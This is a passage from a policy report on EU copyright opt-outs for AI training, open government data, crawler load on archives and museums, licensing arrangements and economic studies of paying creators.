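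One likely reason is that the portal is mainly a catalogue. According to the Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library*, its directory links to data that departments, councils and other public bodies publish. A crawler that copies a catalogue page gets the title and description of an unemployment table, but not necessarily the numbers. The ODI adds that the portal describes its datasets in a metadata standard that Common Crawl doesn't fully support. Even if a developer trained on the table, a model seldom memorises a figure that appears only once in its training data. The models' failure to recall the statistics in the test therefore doesn't show that developers had left them out.

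For a data holder, the difference between prose and tables matters more than the exact percentages. The government's written guidance seems to have reached the models without special effort by the government, but its statistics hardly did, although the licence allowed their use. Opting the portal out of training would therefore have withheld very little that the models could repeat.

Later work from the ODI and others tested whether models answer everyday questions about public services correctly. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), Majithia, Shinde and colleagues copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk, as the site's re-use policy allows, and had a language model turn them into 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. They tested 11 models on some of the questions.

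A small language model split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the expected answer. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when the expected answer supports the claims and when the claims cover its facts. Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but individual scores varied widely between questions. When given no example answers, no model declined more than 1.4% of questions, so a person whose question a model handled badly would usually get a wrong answer rather than a warning.

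The scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average, and its answers contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers. Its score of 0.87 required the checking model to accept roughly three-quarters of its claims as supported by a much shorter text. However, Majithia and colleagues found that people mostly agreed with the automatic checks in a sample of 100 outputs. Newer models have replaced most of those they tested. The scores also can't show where a model learned a rule, because many other websites repeat what gov.uk publishes.

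If a model has learned last year's benefit rates, neither an open licence nor an opt-out lets the agency that published them correct the model. The agency can only publish the new rates where developers can collect them to train the next model, or where a chatbot can find them by searching the web.

### Making official data easier for AI to use

In early 2026, the British government began turning data.gov.uk into a National Data Library, with curated collections of frequently requested data alongside the old directory. The ODI built its own prototype, NDL-Lite, to test the idea. *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* (Horton, March 2026) describes the prototype, which combines more than 100,000 files from six public sources.

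According to the Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library*, AI agents found government data hard to use and often looked elsewhere. In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl gives crime statistics as an example. A search returned many local releases that were not comparable, and an important Home Office dataset on the portal dated from 2018. A newer version existed, but the prototype could not get it through the Office for National Statistics (ONS) API. The ONS's own economic data worked much better because the titles were clear and the files clean and consistent.

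Simperl is the ODI's research director, and the institute has argued since 2024 that the government should improve its datasets before building the library. The findings suit that argument, but a crime dataset last updated in 2018 is still a problem.

The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) addresses some of these complaints. It tells public bodies to document their datasets, keep both detailed and summary versions, and offer bulk downloads as well as APIs. It advises against CSV files for complex or very large AI uses. It also recommends limiting how many requests each user can send to an API, which protects the server without denying anyone access.

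The guidelines also recommend the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application request data from an outside source. A model can then look up the unemployment rate without having memorised it. This approach, called grounding, suits statistics far better than training does, because the office only has to update a figure once and the next request returns the new one. An office that runs the connection itself can also see how people use the data, which it can't do once a table is in a training dataset.

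There is still little evidence that MCP works. The Government Digital Service and the National Archives tried it on legal data at a hackathon with 40 lawyers, officials and engineers. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports a significant improvement in AI outputs but gives no figures. It also argues that the government should focus on checking whether AI answers are right rather than build a legal chatbot to compete with the largest AI companies.

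### Models trained only on open material

If developers could build good models from open material alone, websites that opt out of AI training would matter less to them. The French company Pleias has tested this with Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 2 trillion tokens that is meant to contain only material that is out of copyright or under an open licence.

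| Part of Common Corpus | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Old books and newspapers | 886 billion | 44% |
| Government, legal and financial documents | 407 billion | 20% |
| Computer code | 283 billion | 14% |
| Scientific papers | 281 billion | 14% |
| Wikipedia, video transcripts and other web sources | 73 billion | 4% |
| Wikidata, converted into sentences | 68 billion | 3% |

The government part is mostly prose, with nearly half coming from the US patent office and about a quarter from EU institutions. The team removed CSV files from the code collection, along with files in which at least 75% of the characters were digits. This filtering is sensible for training a language model, but it suggests that a statistical office would have trouble getting its tables into such a corpus even if it wanted to.

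The team checked licences differently depending on the material. For scientific papers, it searched a catalogue that records licences and kept only those under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0, or in the public domain. For books published outside the US, it calculated when copyright expired by adding 70 years to the author's date of death. If it couldn't identify the author, it generally accepted only works published before 1884. American publications had to be more than 95 years old.

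Langlais and colleagues left out openly licensed pages from general web crawls because their licences are hard to interpret. A Creative Commons logo at the bottom of a blog may apply to the whole blog or to one photograph. The government documents raise a similar difficulty because they include annual reports that companies filed with the US financial regulator. Langlais and colleagues treat these reports as public domain, but companies wrote them, and publication by a regulator does not by itself end a company's copyright.

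The team trained two small models on the corpus. The larger one has 1.2 billion parameters. The table compares it with Google's Gemma 3 and with OLMo, another model trained on a published dataset. In each test the model chooses between two options, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Test, in several languages | Common Corpus model | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.699 |
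| Choosing the right ending for a story (XStoryCloze) | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 0.541 | 0.593 | 0.518 |

Langlais and colleagues describe their models as comparable to others of the same size. This is true on the grammar test, but on the other two the model does only slightly better than guessing, and Gemma is clearly ahead. The comparison with OLMo also slightly favours their model, because OLMo's training data is mostly English.

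The Common Pile, a similar dataset of about 1 trillion English tokens, provides stronger evidence. Its creators used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, which performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. Open material is therefore enough for a usable model, but probably not for a leading one, because developers were already training on 14 to 36 trillion tokens by mid-2025. Langlais and colleagues accept that their own corpus alone can support only small models.

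The Common Corpus paper also compared its collection with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a training set made from Common Crawl, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. Much of the Common Corpus material was in PDFs, while web crawls mostly pick up ordinary web pages. The paper uses the term "open data paradox" to describe how a great deal of open content exists but little of it is visible online or in the main training datasets. The Open Data Institute found much the same with British statistics. Publishers who want developers to use their data may gain more from providing a well-documented bulk file than from adopting a more permissive licence.

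### The Dutch national library

Around the start of 2024, the Dutch national library, the KB, changed the terms of use of two of its sites and took technical measures against crawling by commercial AI companies. The sites are Delpher, a large collection of digitised newspapers, books and magazines, and DBNL, a library of Dutch literature.

The KB objected in an announcement that such companies take material without permission and don't disclose how they use it. In *AI statement*, Kleppe adds that the companies fail to respect copyright, name their sources or handle personal data responsibly. The library still wants researchers to use its collections and promises that the measures will not hinder them.

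The KB objects mainly to how certain companies behave, while most reservations are directed at a type of use. The library is working with GPT-NL, a project to build an open Dutch language model. According to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*, it values the project's use of lawfully obtained data and wants copyright owners to receive fair compensation. The partners also began studying whether GPT-NL could improve search in the library's collections. A partnership agreement can allow use on the condition that developers ask first and pay the authors, which a robots.txt file can't express.

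The KB's case also shows the limits of blocking crawlers. Common Corpus includes Dutch books and periodicals from Delpher, all published before 1884. Langlais and colleagues do not say when they copied them, so they may have done so before the library took its measures. These works are out of copyright, so there is no copyright to reserve, and any company can now download them from Common Corpus without visiting Delpher. The library is in a stronger position with recent works, but writers and publishers hold most of the rights to those.

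### Servers that cannot cope

Many institutions complain that crawlers make their websites stop working. This problem is separate from training, since a museum may be happy for companies to train on its pictures and still object when thousands of simultaneous requests take its catalogue offline.

*Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* reports Weinberg's April 2025 survey of galleries, libraries, archives and museums for the GLAM-E Lab, which helps such institutions open their collections. Of the 43 that replied, 39 had seen traffic increase. Twenty-seven of these attributed the increase at least partly to bots, and another seven thought bots might be responsible.

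One collection normally had about 500 visits a day, but about once a month it had around 10,000. At another institution, bots pushed a server from less than a quarter of its capacity to 100% within minutes. Staff restarted it, but it was overloaded again immediately. The bots left about half an hour after they arrived. At a university library in North Carolina, "Finnish" and "music" appeared together in about 15 searches in November 2024 and in 11,329 on a single day in December.

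Bot traffic also distorts the figures that institutions report to their funders. One respondent counted a million visits in March 2025, but only 125,000 after removing suspected bots.

Research repositories report similar trouble. Shearer and Walk surveyed repositories for COAR, the international association of open access repositories, and 66 replied. More than 90% of those had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory.

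Neither survey shows how common the problem is. Weinberg sent the questions to mailing lists and acknowledges that institutions in difficulty were more likely to answer. A library without server problems has little reason to answer a questionnaire or publish a statement about bots. Case reports generally have the same bias. They also can't show what most institutions want, or whether a policy worked, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. But they establish that serious disruption happens to institutions of many sizes on several continents.

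The respondents also had to guess who was behind the traffic, which Weinberg calls "more art than science". Some bots gave their names, but others used hundreds of thousands of internet addresses to avoid being identified. Respondents found robots.txt nearly useless, whereas the best-known training crawlers obeyed it in a controlled test. The results may differ because the worst traffic comes from less scrupulous operators. Some of that traffic may have nothing to do with AI.

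Weinberg found no sign that bots treated openly licensed collections differently from closed ones. The survey was too small to rule out a difference, but an institution probably shouldn't expect a stricter licence to reduce its bot traffic.

Blocking did help. Some institutions blocked groups of internet addresses or whole countries and territories, including Singapore and Brazil. Others paid companies such as Cloudflare for protection. These measures can also keep out people the institution wants to reach. One collection's filter mistook a school for a bot, and the collection could only tell the school to contact Cloudflare. LaLIST's *Open repositories are being profoundly impacted by AI bots and other crawlers* (2025) quotes a warning from COAR that repositories that blocked machines also shut out academic indexes and directories. COAR has since published a website of countermeasures but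 found no "silver bullet", according to an announcement Goldenberg-Hart shared in *Dealing with AI Bots*.

Most respondents were reluctant to put their collections behind a login, even a free one, because they exist to give the public access. One respondent also has many partners whose software accesses its collection automatically.

Archives can also suffer when other holders try to protect their content from AI companies. Some news publishers now block the Internet Archive, which preserves old versions of websites, because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, the Archive already limits bulk downloads, and the director of its Wayback Machine calls the project "collateral damage".

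### Between refusal and unconditional permission

Institutions have also tried arrangements that give them something other than the right to say no. Some of these still depend on developers' goodwill.

| Arrangement | What the holder gains | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid data service | Income and less load on the website | Make users pay if they can copy the data elsewhere |
| Individual licence for data mining | Knowledge of who is mining the data and why, and the chance to set conditions | Control uses that a copyright exception allows |
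| CC signals | A standard way to request credit or support | Turn the request into a duty if the licence already permits training |
| CommonsDB | A record that a work is free to use, which can be matched to copies | Restrict training |

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has the best-known paid service. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, so Wikimedia cannot simply withdraw permission to train on it, but serving that text to crawlers is expensive. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can deliver cheaply because it stores them close to readers. Bots also request obscure pages, which must come from its central servers. According to Weinberg, Wikimedia found in 2025 that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic.

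It offers an API that gives companies reliable access to content in a consistent format, which they pay for even though the content itself is free. A small museum may struggle to do the same. One of Weinberg's respondents considered offering an API but decided against it because bots might keep using the pages designed for people. The museum would then have paid for an unused service without reducing traffic to its website.

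A free bulk file is simpler. It brings in no money, but one download can replace thousands of page requests. Langlais and colleagues built much of their historical collection from files that libraries had prepared for bulk download, including American newspapers from the Library of Congress. An institution can still limit requests to its website, since anyone who wants the whole collection can download the file.

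The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets anyone copy and publish British court judgments, including commercially, but excludes "computational analysis". Anyone who wants to train AI on the judgments, mine them in bulk or index them for a search engine needs a separate licence. Applying is free, according to The National Archives' *When you need permission*. The UK's courts service, HMCTS (2026), requires a similar licence for analysing data about hearings.

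Judgments contain personal details about people who did not choose to be in them, and the National Archives says the extra licence protects personal data and the administration of justice. The ordinary terms would also be difficult to apply to a trained model. They require publishers to use the current version of a judgment and to remove any that the National Archives has withdrawn, but a developer can't reliably delete one judgment from a model.

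The excluded uses still need permission unless a copyright exception applies. The UK has an exception for non-commercial research, so a university may be able to analyse judgments without applying for permission. It has no exception for general commercial mining. In the EU, a company could rely on Article 4 unless the rightholder had validly reserved the rights, and a public body would also have to justify the restriction under open-data law. The British arrangement would be difficult to copy in most EU countries, though the privacy argument for it would be much the same.

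Creative Commons proposed CC signals in June 2025 for people who look after large collections and want something back from AI developers. A holder could ask for credit alone or for credit plus one of the following: a contribution to the collection, a contribution to the wider community that produces open material, or the release of the resulting AI system on open terms. These requests are closer to what many open-data projects want than a simple refusal is. For example, a local archive might ask a large company to help with its hosting costs and ask a student only for credit.

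If a public archive has released its data under CC BY, an AI company already has permission to use it and can ignore a request for payment. Creative Commons is relying largely on companies accepting a shared norm. The archive would be in a stronger position to ask for payment if it had reserved its rights and not yet granted an open licence.

CommonsDB, an EU-funded prototype, is a registry of works that are in the public domain or under an open licence. It uses the same kind of content fingerprint as the proposed opt-out registry. A developer who finds an old photograph on an unfamiliar website could check whether a library has declared it free to use. This gives the library no control over training, but it could prevent someone else's mistaken opt-out from keeping the photograph out of a dataset. The developer needs a copy of the photograph to look up its fingerprint, however, so the registry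 can't help if a crawler obeys a hosting company's default opt-out and never fetches the file.

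## What surveys, economic studies and policy reviews say about the value of opting out

Opting out lets a rightholder refuse AI training, but Article 4 provides no payment for doing so. Any income has to come from a developer who wants the material enough to negotiate. Refusals also leave developers and the people who use their models worse off. Economists have started to estimate these gains and losses, mostly with theoretical models, because there is very little data on what European rightholders have earned by opting out.

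### What rightholders say they want

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of European rightholders whether they know about the opt-out, have used it or have gained anything from it. The survey about robots.txt covered only artists, most of them in North America.

In spring 2026, the Commission ran a survey on the 2019 directive, which was open until 14 June. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Europe’s next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality*, it asked how far rightholders had used opt-outs. Respondents could choose from ten categories for rightholder representatives, but there was only one for research bodies and none for end users. The responses will probably reflect organised rightholders more than small website owners who don't know they can opt out.

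In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office asked the public whether AI training should depend on an opt-in or an opt-out, as part of a wider inquiry that drew over 10,000 comments. In *A Thousand Times No*, a panel discussion, Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025) describe two broad groups. Copyright owners thought an opt-out would be burdensome, would come too late once a model was trained, and would depend on every website that carried a copy, including pirate sites. AI companies and their supporters thought an opt-out might be the only effective way to develop these systems. People who write to a government office tend to have strong views, so the comments are a good source of arguments but don't reliably show how common each view is.

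Some rightholders opt out because they want to negotiate. VG Bild-Kunst, a German collecting society for visual artists, opts out collectively for the people it represents. It says in its *Reservation of rights for text and data mining (TDM)* that they do not oppose AI but want control over their works and fair payment for training. A collective opt-out also spares each artist from writing one, although a crawler still has to match the society's statement to pictures on thousands of other websites.

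### Photographers whose pictures became training data

The best evidence on how people react to AI training comes from Unsplash, a large free stock photo platform. In 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train commercial AI. Christian Peukert and four co-authors compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. Their study won the best paper award at DRUID 2026, an academic conference, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*.

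The photographers in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and their uploads slowed substantially. Professionals and successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs. The variety and novelty of the uploaded pictures also changed.

The comparison helps to rule out other explanations. If photographers had lost interest in Unsplash during 2020, both groups should have uploaded less. But the comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, which is less certain if Unsplash chose pictures that were unusual or especially popular.

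These photographers had already agreed to let people use their pictures for free, yet some treated AI training differently. This should concern open-data projects that depend on volunteers. A mapping project could lose contributors after an AI company uses its maps, even if the licence has always allowed that use. But mappers may have different motives, and nobody seems to have run a similar study on them.

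The study shows how people reacted when a platform released their work for training, but it did not test whether an opt-out beforehand would have kept them on the platform. The release also came before image generators were widely available. Photographers might react more strongly today because a model can now compete with them, or less strongly because they assume companies have already used their work.

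If an opt-out keeps contributors on a platform, AI developers benefit too, since they need new material. But each developer has little reason to limit its own use of contributors' work to keep them there, because its competitors would also benefit from the new pictures.

### What happens when creators are paid

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which such payments leave creators more exposed to competition from AI. It models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI system trained on them. The model has two creators, one of whom produces better work, and consumers differ in which style they prefer.

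The researchers compare two sets of rules:

- **No payment:** creators must allow training if they want to sell on the platform.
- **Payment and opt-out:** creators may refuse training, and those who allow it share part of the revenue from AI pictures.

A consumer's benefit from a creator's picture is *q − P − x*, where *q* is the picture's quality, *P* is its price and *x* is the distance between the consumer's taste and the creator's style. Consumers buy if their benefit is at least zero, so the creator's market share is *q − P*. The AI matches every consumer's taste exactly, so the platform can charge AI customers the full value of their picture.

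Suppose the two creators' quality is 0.4 and 0.8, and the AI's is 0.7. Creators receive 30% of the revenue that the rules entitle them to share, and staying on the platform costs each of them 2% of their quality. The model's equations then give these results:

| | No payment | Payment and opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Weaker creator's market share | 8% | 0% |
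| Stronger creator's market share | 48% | 5% |
| AI's market share | 43% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's income before costs | 0.008 | 0.100 |

If creators are not paid for training data, the weaker creator stays only if her own sales cover her costs. The platform needs her data, so it keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for her to sell some. Once creators are paid, she earns more from the AI's sales than she did from her own. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' pictures and moves buyers to the AI. Both creators earn more, but consumers lose because the platform takes nearly all of the benefit they used to keep.

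The result depends on a platform that sells human and AI work side by side and controls both prices, a position nobody has on the open web. The model also assumes that a creator who leaves takes her training data with her, whereas a museum that opts out cannot recall copies in old crawls. Finally, the model's platform splits AI revenue equally among creators. Luo and colleagues find that if it instead paid them according to their contribution, those whose data added little might leave.

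The researchers also note that creators who could opt out but received no payment would have no incentive to allow training, because it would improve a competitor without raising their own sales. Yet few ordinary European websites opt out, perhaps partly because many of their owners don't compete with AI. The model fits a photographer much better than a health ministry, which doesn't sell its advice and gains if chatbots repeat it correctly.

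Other economists have studied when training should require permission. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a model by Gans, in which copyright improves welfare if a small model uses works whose owners can be identified and paid in advance. For large models trained on the web, advance licensing is infeasible and the effects are ambiguous. Gans therefore suggests allowing the training and letting rightholders who suffer harm claim compensation afterwards.

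In Yang and Zhang's model, generous rules for developers can help when training data is abundant but do harm when new human work is scarce. Data can become scarcer, as it did on a small scale when some Unsplash photographers stopped uploading. A weather service, by contrast, measures rainfall because that is its job, and it will continue whether or not AI companies pay. The incentive argument for payment is therefore much weaker for most government data than for photographs, news or the work of volunteers.

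### What opt-outs may cost everyone else

Biga estimates that, in his central scenario, AI could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035 if text and data mining were unrestricted. The present opt-out keeps €942 billion of this, or 79%, compared with an opt-in regime. He estimates that letting rightholders refuse costs the other €258 billion.

The €942 billion figure depends heavily on what the opt-out is compared with. In Biga's scenario, an opt-in regime would "substantially slow down" AI development, so the advantage of an opt-out would shrink if licensing caused less delay. Meta funded the project, which is another reason for caution.

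The €258 billion is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' finding that small models trained without the opted-out websites scored almost as well on general tests. But opt-outs can impose costs that test scores don't measure, such as the work of finding and interpreting reservations.

Biga's argument about transaction costs is more persuasive than his totals. If developers needed permission for everything, too many owners could block a dataset, which economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. If each agreement took an hour, one person working full-time would need about 600 years to reach agreements with the owners of a million websites. An opt-out lets the developer use everything that nobody has reserved and negotiate only for the rest.

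This matters most to small developers, because a start-up or a university spin-off usually can't employ a licensing department as a large company can. Biga also warns that countries with restrictive rules may miss the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. Losing a few large websites could matter more for a language with relatively little text online than for English.

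But widespread opt-outs would create a milder version of the same inequality. The Apertus team left reserved material out of its training data, whereas a richer developer could have bought licences to some of it. That advantage grows with the number of valuable websites that opt out. Research organisations can mine reserved works under Article 3 anyway, so an opt-out system, compared with an opt-in one, mainly benefits companies and those researchers who don't qualify for that exception.

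Biga also argues that the EU should let AI companies develop profitable products before making them pay, because early fees could destroy revenue that creators might later share. But an illustrator who is losing commissions now may have left the profession before there is any revenue to share.

### Who can bargain

Whether an opt-out leads to a licence depends on each side's outside option, which is what it can do without a licence. A newspaper is in a strong position if the AI company needs its content more than it needs the company's money. Schrepel disputes Advocate General Szpunar's view that publishers can bargain from strength, objecting that Szpunar never examines either side's outside option in his opinion.

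He adds that five competition authorities (those of France, Germany, Spain and the UK, and the European Commission) have looked at bargaining between publishers and Google since 2020. None found that publishers could bargain effectively, and Szpunar cites none of them. This evidence concerns news, Google and answers built from live pages, so it does not directly measure the market for training data. But it suggests that owning a right and being free to withhold content may not be enough to bargain effectively, even for organised publishers with lawyers.

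Some holders have nevertheless sold access for training. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites 2024 reports that the discussion site Reddit had made $203 million from licensing its data, and that Google had signed a $60 million deal with Reddit. Google also made an agreement with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each site offers a vast amount of text through one contract, signed by the platform rather than by the users who wrote the text.

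The Stack Overflow agreement is relevant to open-data projects because its users' posts are under CC BY-SA. As with Wikimedia's paid service, the buyer may be paying for reliable access rather than permission. A town archive with 300 catalogue pages has much less to offer. If a developer paid €100 million for a billion pages, at the same price per page, the archive would receive €30, less than it would cost to have someone read the contract.

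None of these deals shows that reserving rights under Article 4 led to the payment. The most suggestive evidence comes from newspapers such as Le Monde, which seem to combine licences with opt-outs. Even there, the opt-out may only protect a deal that the publisher's size and reputation had already made possible.

Paul Keller co-edits the IETF vocabulary for opt-outs but doubts that opt-outs can create a market for training licences. In Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, he calls the protection they offer "hypothetical" at best.

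His main reason is that nobody can determine what one work contributes to a model trained on billions of them. Methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to individual training examples do not scale to the largest datasets. Tracing becomes even harder when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one. He considers individual licences for training unworkable because there is no value to negotiate over.

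Rightsholders are in a better position when a chatbot retrieves a document to answer a question. The provider can record which document it used, and it has to retrieve the document again for later answers unless it keeps a copy. According to Keller, most known agreements between publishers and AI companies involve this kind of use. A statistical office that offers current figures through an API is in a similar position, although it may not be able to charge much.

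Keller's argument does not rule out bulk licences, which avoid the need to value each work. *Dream machine* (2026) gives the example of Adobe's Firefly, an image model trained on licensed pictures from Adobe's own stock library and on openly licensed and public-domain material. So a developer can build a commercial model without relying on Article 4. Adobe had the advantage of already running a picture library, though critics have complained that the library contained AI-generated images. Openly licensed collections also helped make such a model possible, but their publishers had no opportunity to ask for anything in return because Adobe could use the material without negotiating.

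### A levy instead of a refusal

In *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* (2025), the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben argues that opting out leaves both sides worse off, because the developer loses the work and the author still receives nothing. A licence would solve this, but developers prefer to negotiate with owners of large collections because one contract gives them many works, so small publishers and collecting societies miss out. Models trained mainly on licensed mainstream works may also neglect small languages and minority cultures.

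This is a strong criticism of the opt-out as a source of income, but it doesn't account for people who want to refuse for other reasons. An author who doesn't want a company to imitate her books benefits if the company leaves them out of its training data, even though nobody pays her.

Senftleben also worries that effective opt-outs require rightholders to hand over detailed information about their works, which strengthens the largest technology companies. He also objects that if other regions copied the EU's rules, a developer might have to train a separate model for each territory, which would use more energy. But the developer could avoid this by training one model without anything that rightholders had reserved in any territory.

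He would replace individual deals with a levy that AI companies would pay to collecting societies, which would distribute the money among authors and other rightholders. Developers could use all the material, and rightholders would receive a continuing income without finding the right opt-out signal or negotiating.

The levy would help photographers whose pictures appear on hundreds of websites, since they would no longer need to control every copy. But someone would have to decide how to divide the money, and Keller's point about valuing single works applies too. A collecting society could use a substitute for that value, such as the number of registered works or past royalties, but past royalties would favour established artists. The levy would also remove the choice to refuse if it replaced the opt-out completely.

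Many holders of open data would get little from such a scheme. A table of temperatures may contain no work for which an author could claim a share, and a volunteer mapping project does not usually belong to a collecting society. A ministry that already lets everyone use its reports has little need for compensation. A levy proposed by Creative Commons would suit these holders better. It would pay into a general fund for the open information ecosystem and give individual rightholders no claim to payment. The fund might, for example, cover the server costs of an overloaded archive. The proposal is only an outline so far, and much would depend on who paid and who chose the recipients.

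Hutiri and colleagues want to move consent from training to the moment someone uses a model. Software would check the user's request against the rightholders' conditions. A musician could allow a school to create something in her style but refuse an advertising agency. They argue that consent to training can't be this precise because it covers every later use of the model. The researchers work for Sony AI, part of a group with a large music business, and use music as their case study. The idea fits recognisable songs and voices better than government statistics, which usually have no style to protect.

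Opt-outs could still help create the information that licensing needs. In *Copyright Data Improvement for AI Licensing*, Senftleben, who also criticises opt-outs, proposes a central EU database of the details that rightholders provide when they opt out. Developers could use it to find out whom to ask for permission. An earlier study estimated that poor data made at least 15% of Slovak, Estonian, Hungarian and Dutch musical works difficult to exploit.

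Such databases have a mixed record. A European working group set up in 2008 tried to build a global database of musical works, but the project failed in 2014. The United States succeeded with a music licensing database after a 2018 law created a single licensing body. Photographs are harder to catalogue because there are so many, and documenting one can cost more than the photograph is likely to earn.

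### What governments and legislators have concluded

The U.S. Copyright Office sided with rightholders in its May 2025 report. According to Rendle and colleagues, it found that an opt-out conflicts with the basic principle that using a copyrighted work requires consent. It accepted that Congress could create an exception for AI training, and that an opt-out would preserve some of the owners' rights.

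The British government came much closer to adopting an exception. In December 2024 it proposed one similar to the EU's, and the consultation drew more responses than any other the UK Intellectual Property Office had held. Rendle, a London lawyer, noted in September 2025 that the government recognised how much work the technology for opting out needed before a law could rely on it. The government has since shelved the plan.

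British rightholders keep the stronger legal default. A company that copies their work in the UK for commercial training needs a licence, even if the rightholders haven't opted out. But they still have to discover the copying and pay for a lawsuit.

The European Parliament also considers the existing rules inadequate, and adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, Parliament found that the copyright directive and the AI Act do not sufficiently address licensing and possible infringements. It called for full enforcement, more transparency, support for voluntary licensing and fair payment. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

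Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) presented the European Parliament's vote as a call for new rules to protect creative works. ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) stressed that Parliament had asked for clearer licensing rules rather than an end to the exception. ITIF is an American think tank that opposes broad mandatory licensing. The two readings are compatible, since Parliament could keep the Article 4 exception and still want developers to pay for more of what they use.

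In its reply, the European Commission promised to examine the effects of the exception and to explore new measures on licensing and enforcement, but it did not promise to replace the opt-out. It also mentioned its existing recommendation that AI providers voluntarily tell rightholders, on request, how they have used works from a particular website.

The Commission is reviewing how well the 2019 directive has worked, but Keller reports that it does not currently expect to reopen the directive's text. Separately, it is considering a new law on several copyright topics, including AI. It published a call for evidence on 13 May 2026, and a proposal may follow in 2027, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*. A further consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November, as announced in the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les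 défis*.

The options include better information about the content developers use, mediation or arbitration for licensing disputes, and steps towards appropriate payment. Keller criticises the Commission for treating training and live retrieval as one problem. He thinks mediation might work when a chatbot retrieves identifiable articles, but would be unworkable for a training dataset with billions of pages, where a levy or another collective scheme would be more realistic.

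The review also matters to libraries and museums. The 2019 directive lets them put online many works that are no longer commercially available, such as out-of-print books, and the survey asked whether AI developers should be able to train on these works. Wolters Kluwer warns that restricting such training could complicate efforts to build public AI models. A restriction could also prevent a library from offering part of its own collection to a project it supports.

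Parliament and the Council would still have to approve any proposal made in 2027, and member states would then need time to write a new directive into national law, so rightholders will probably have to rely on the present opt-out for several more years.
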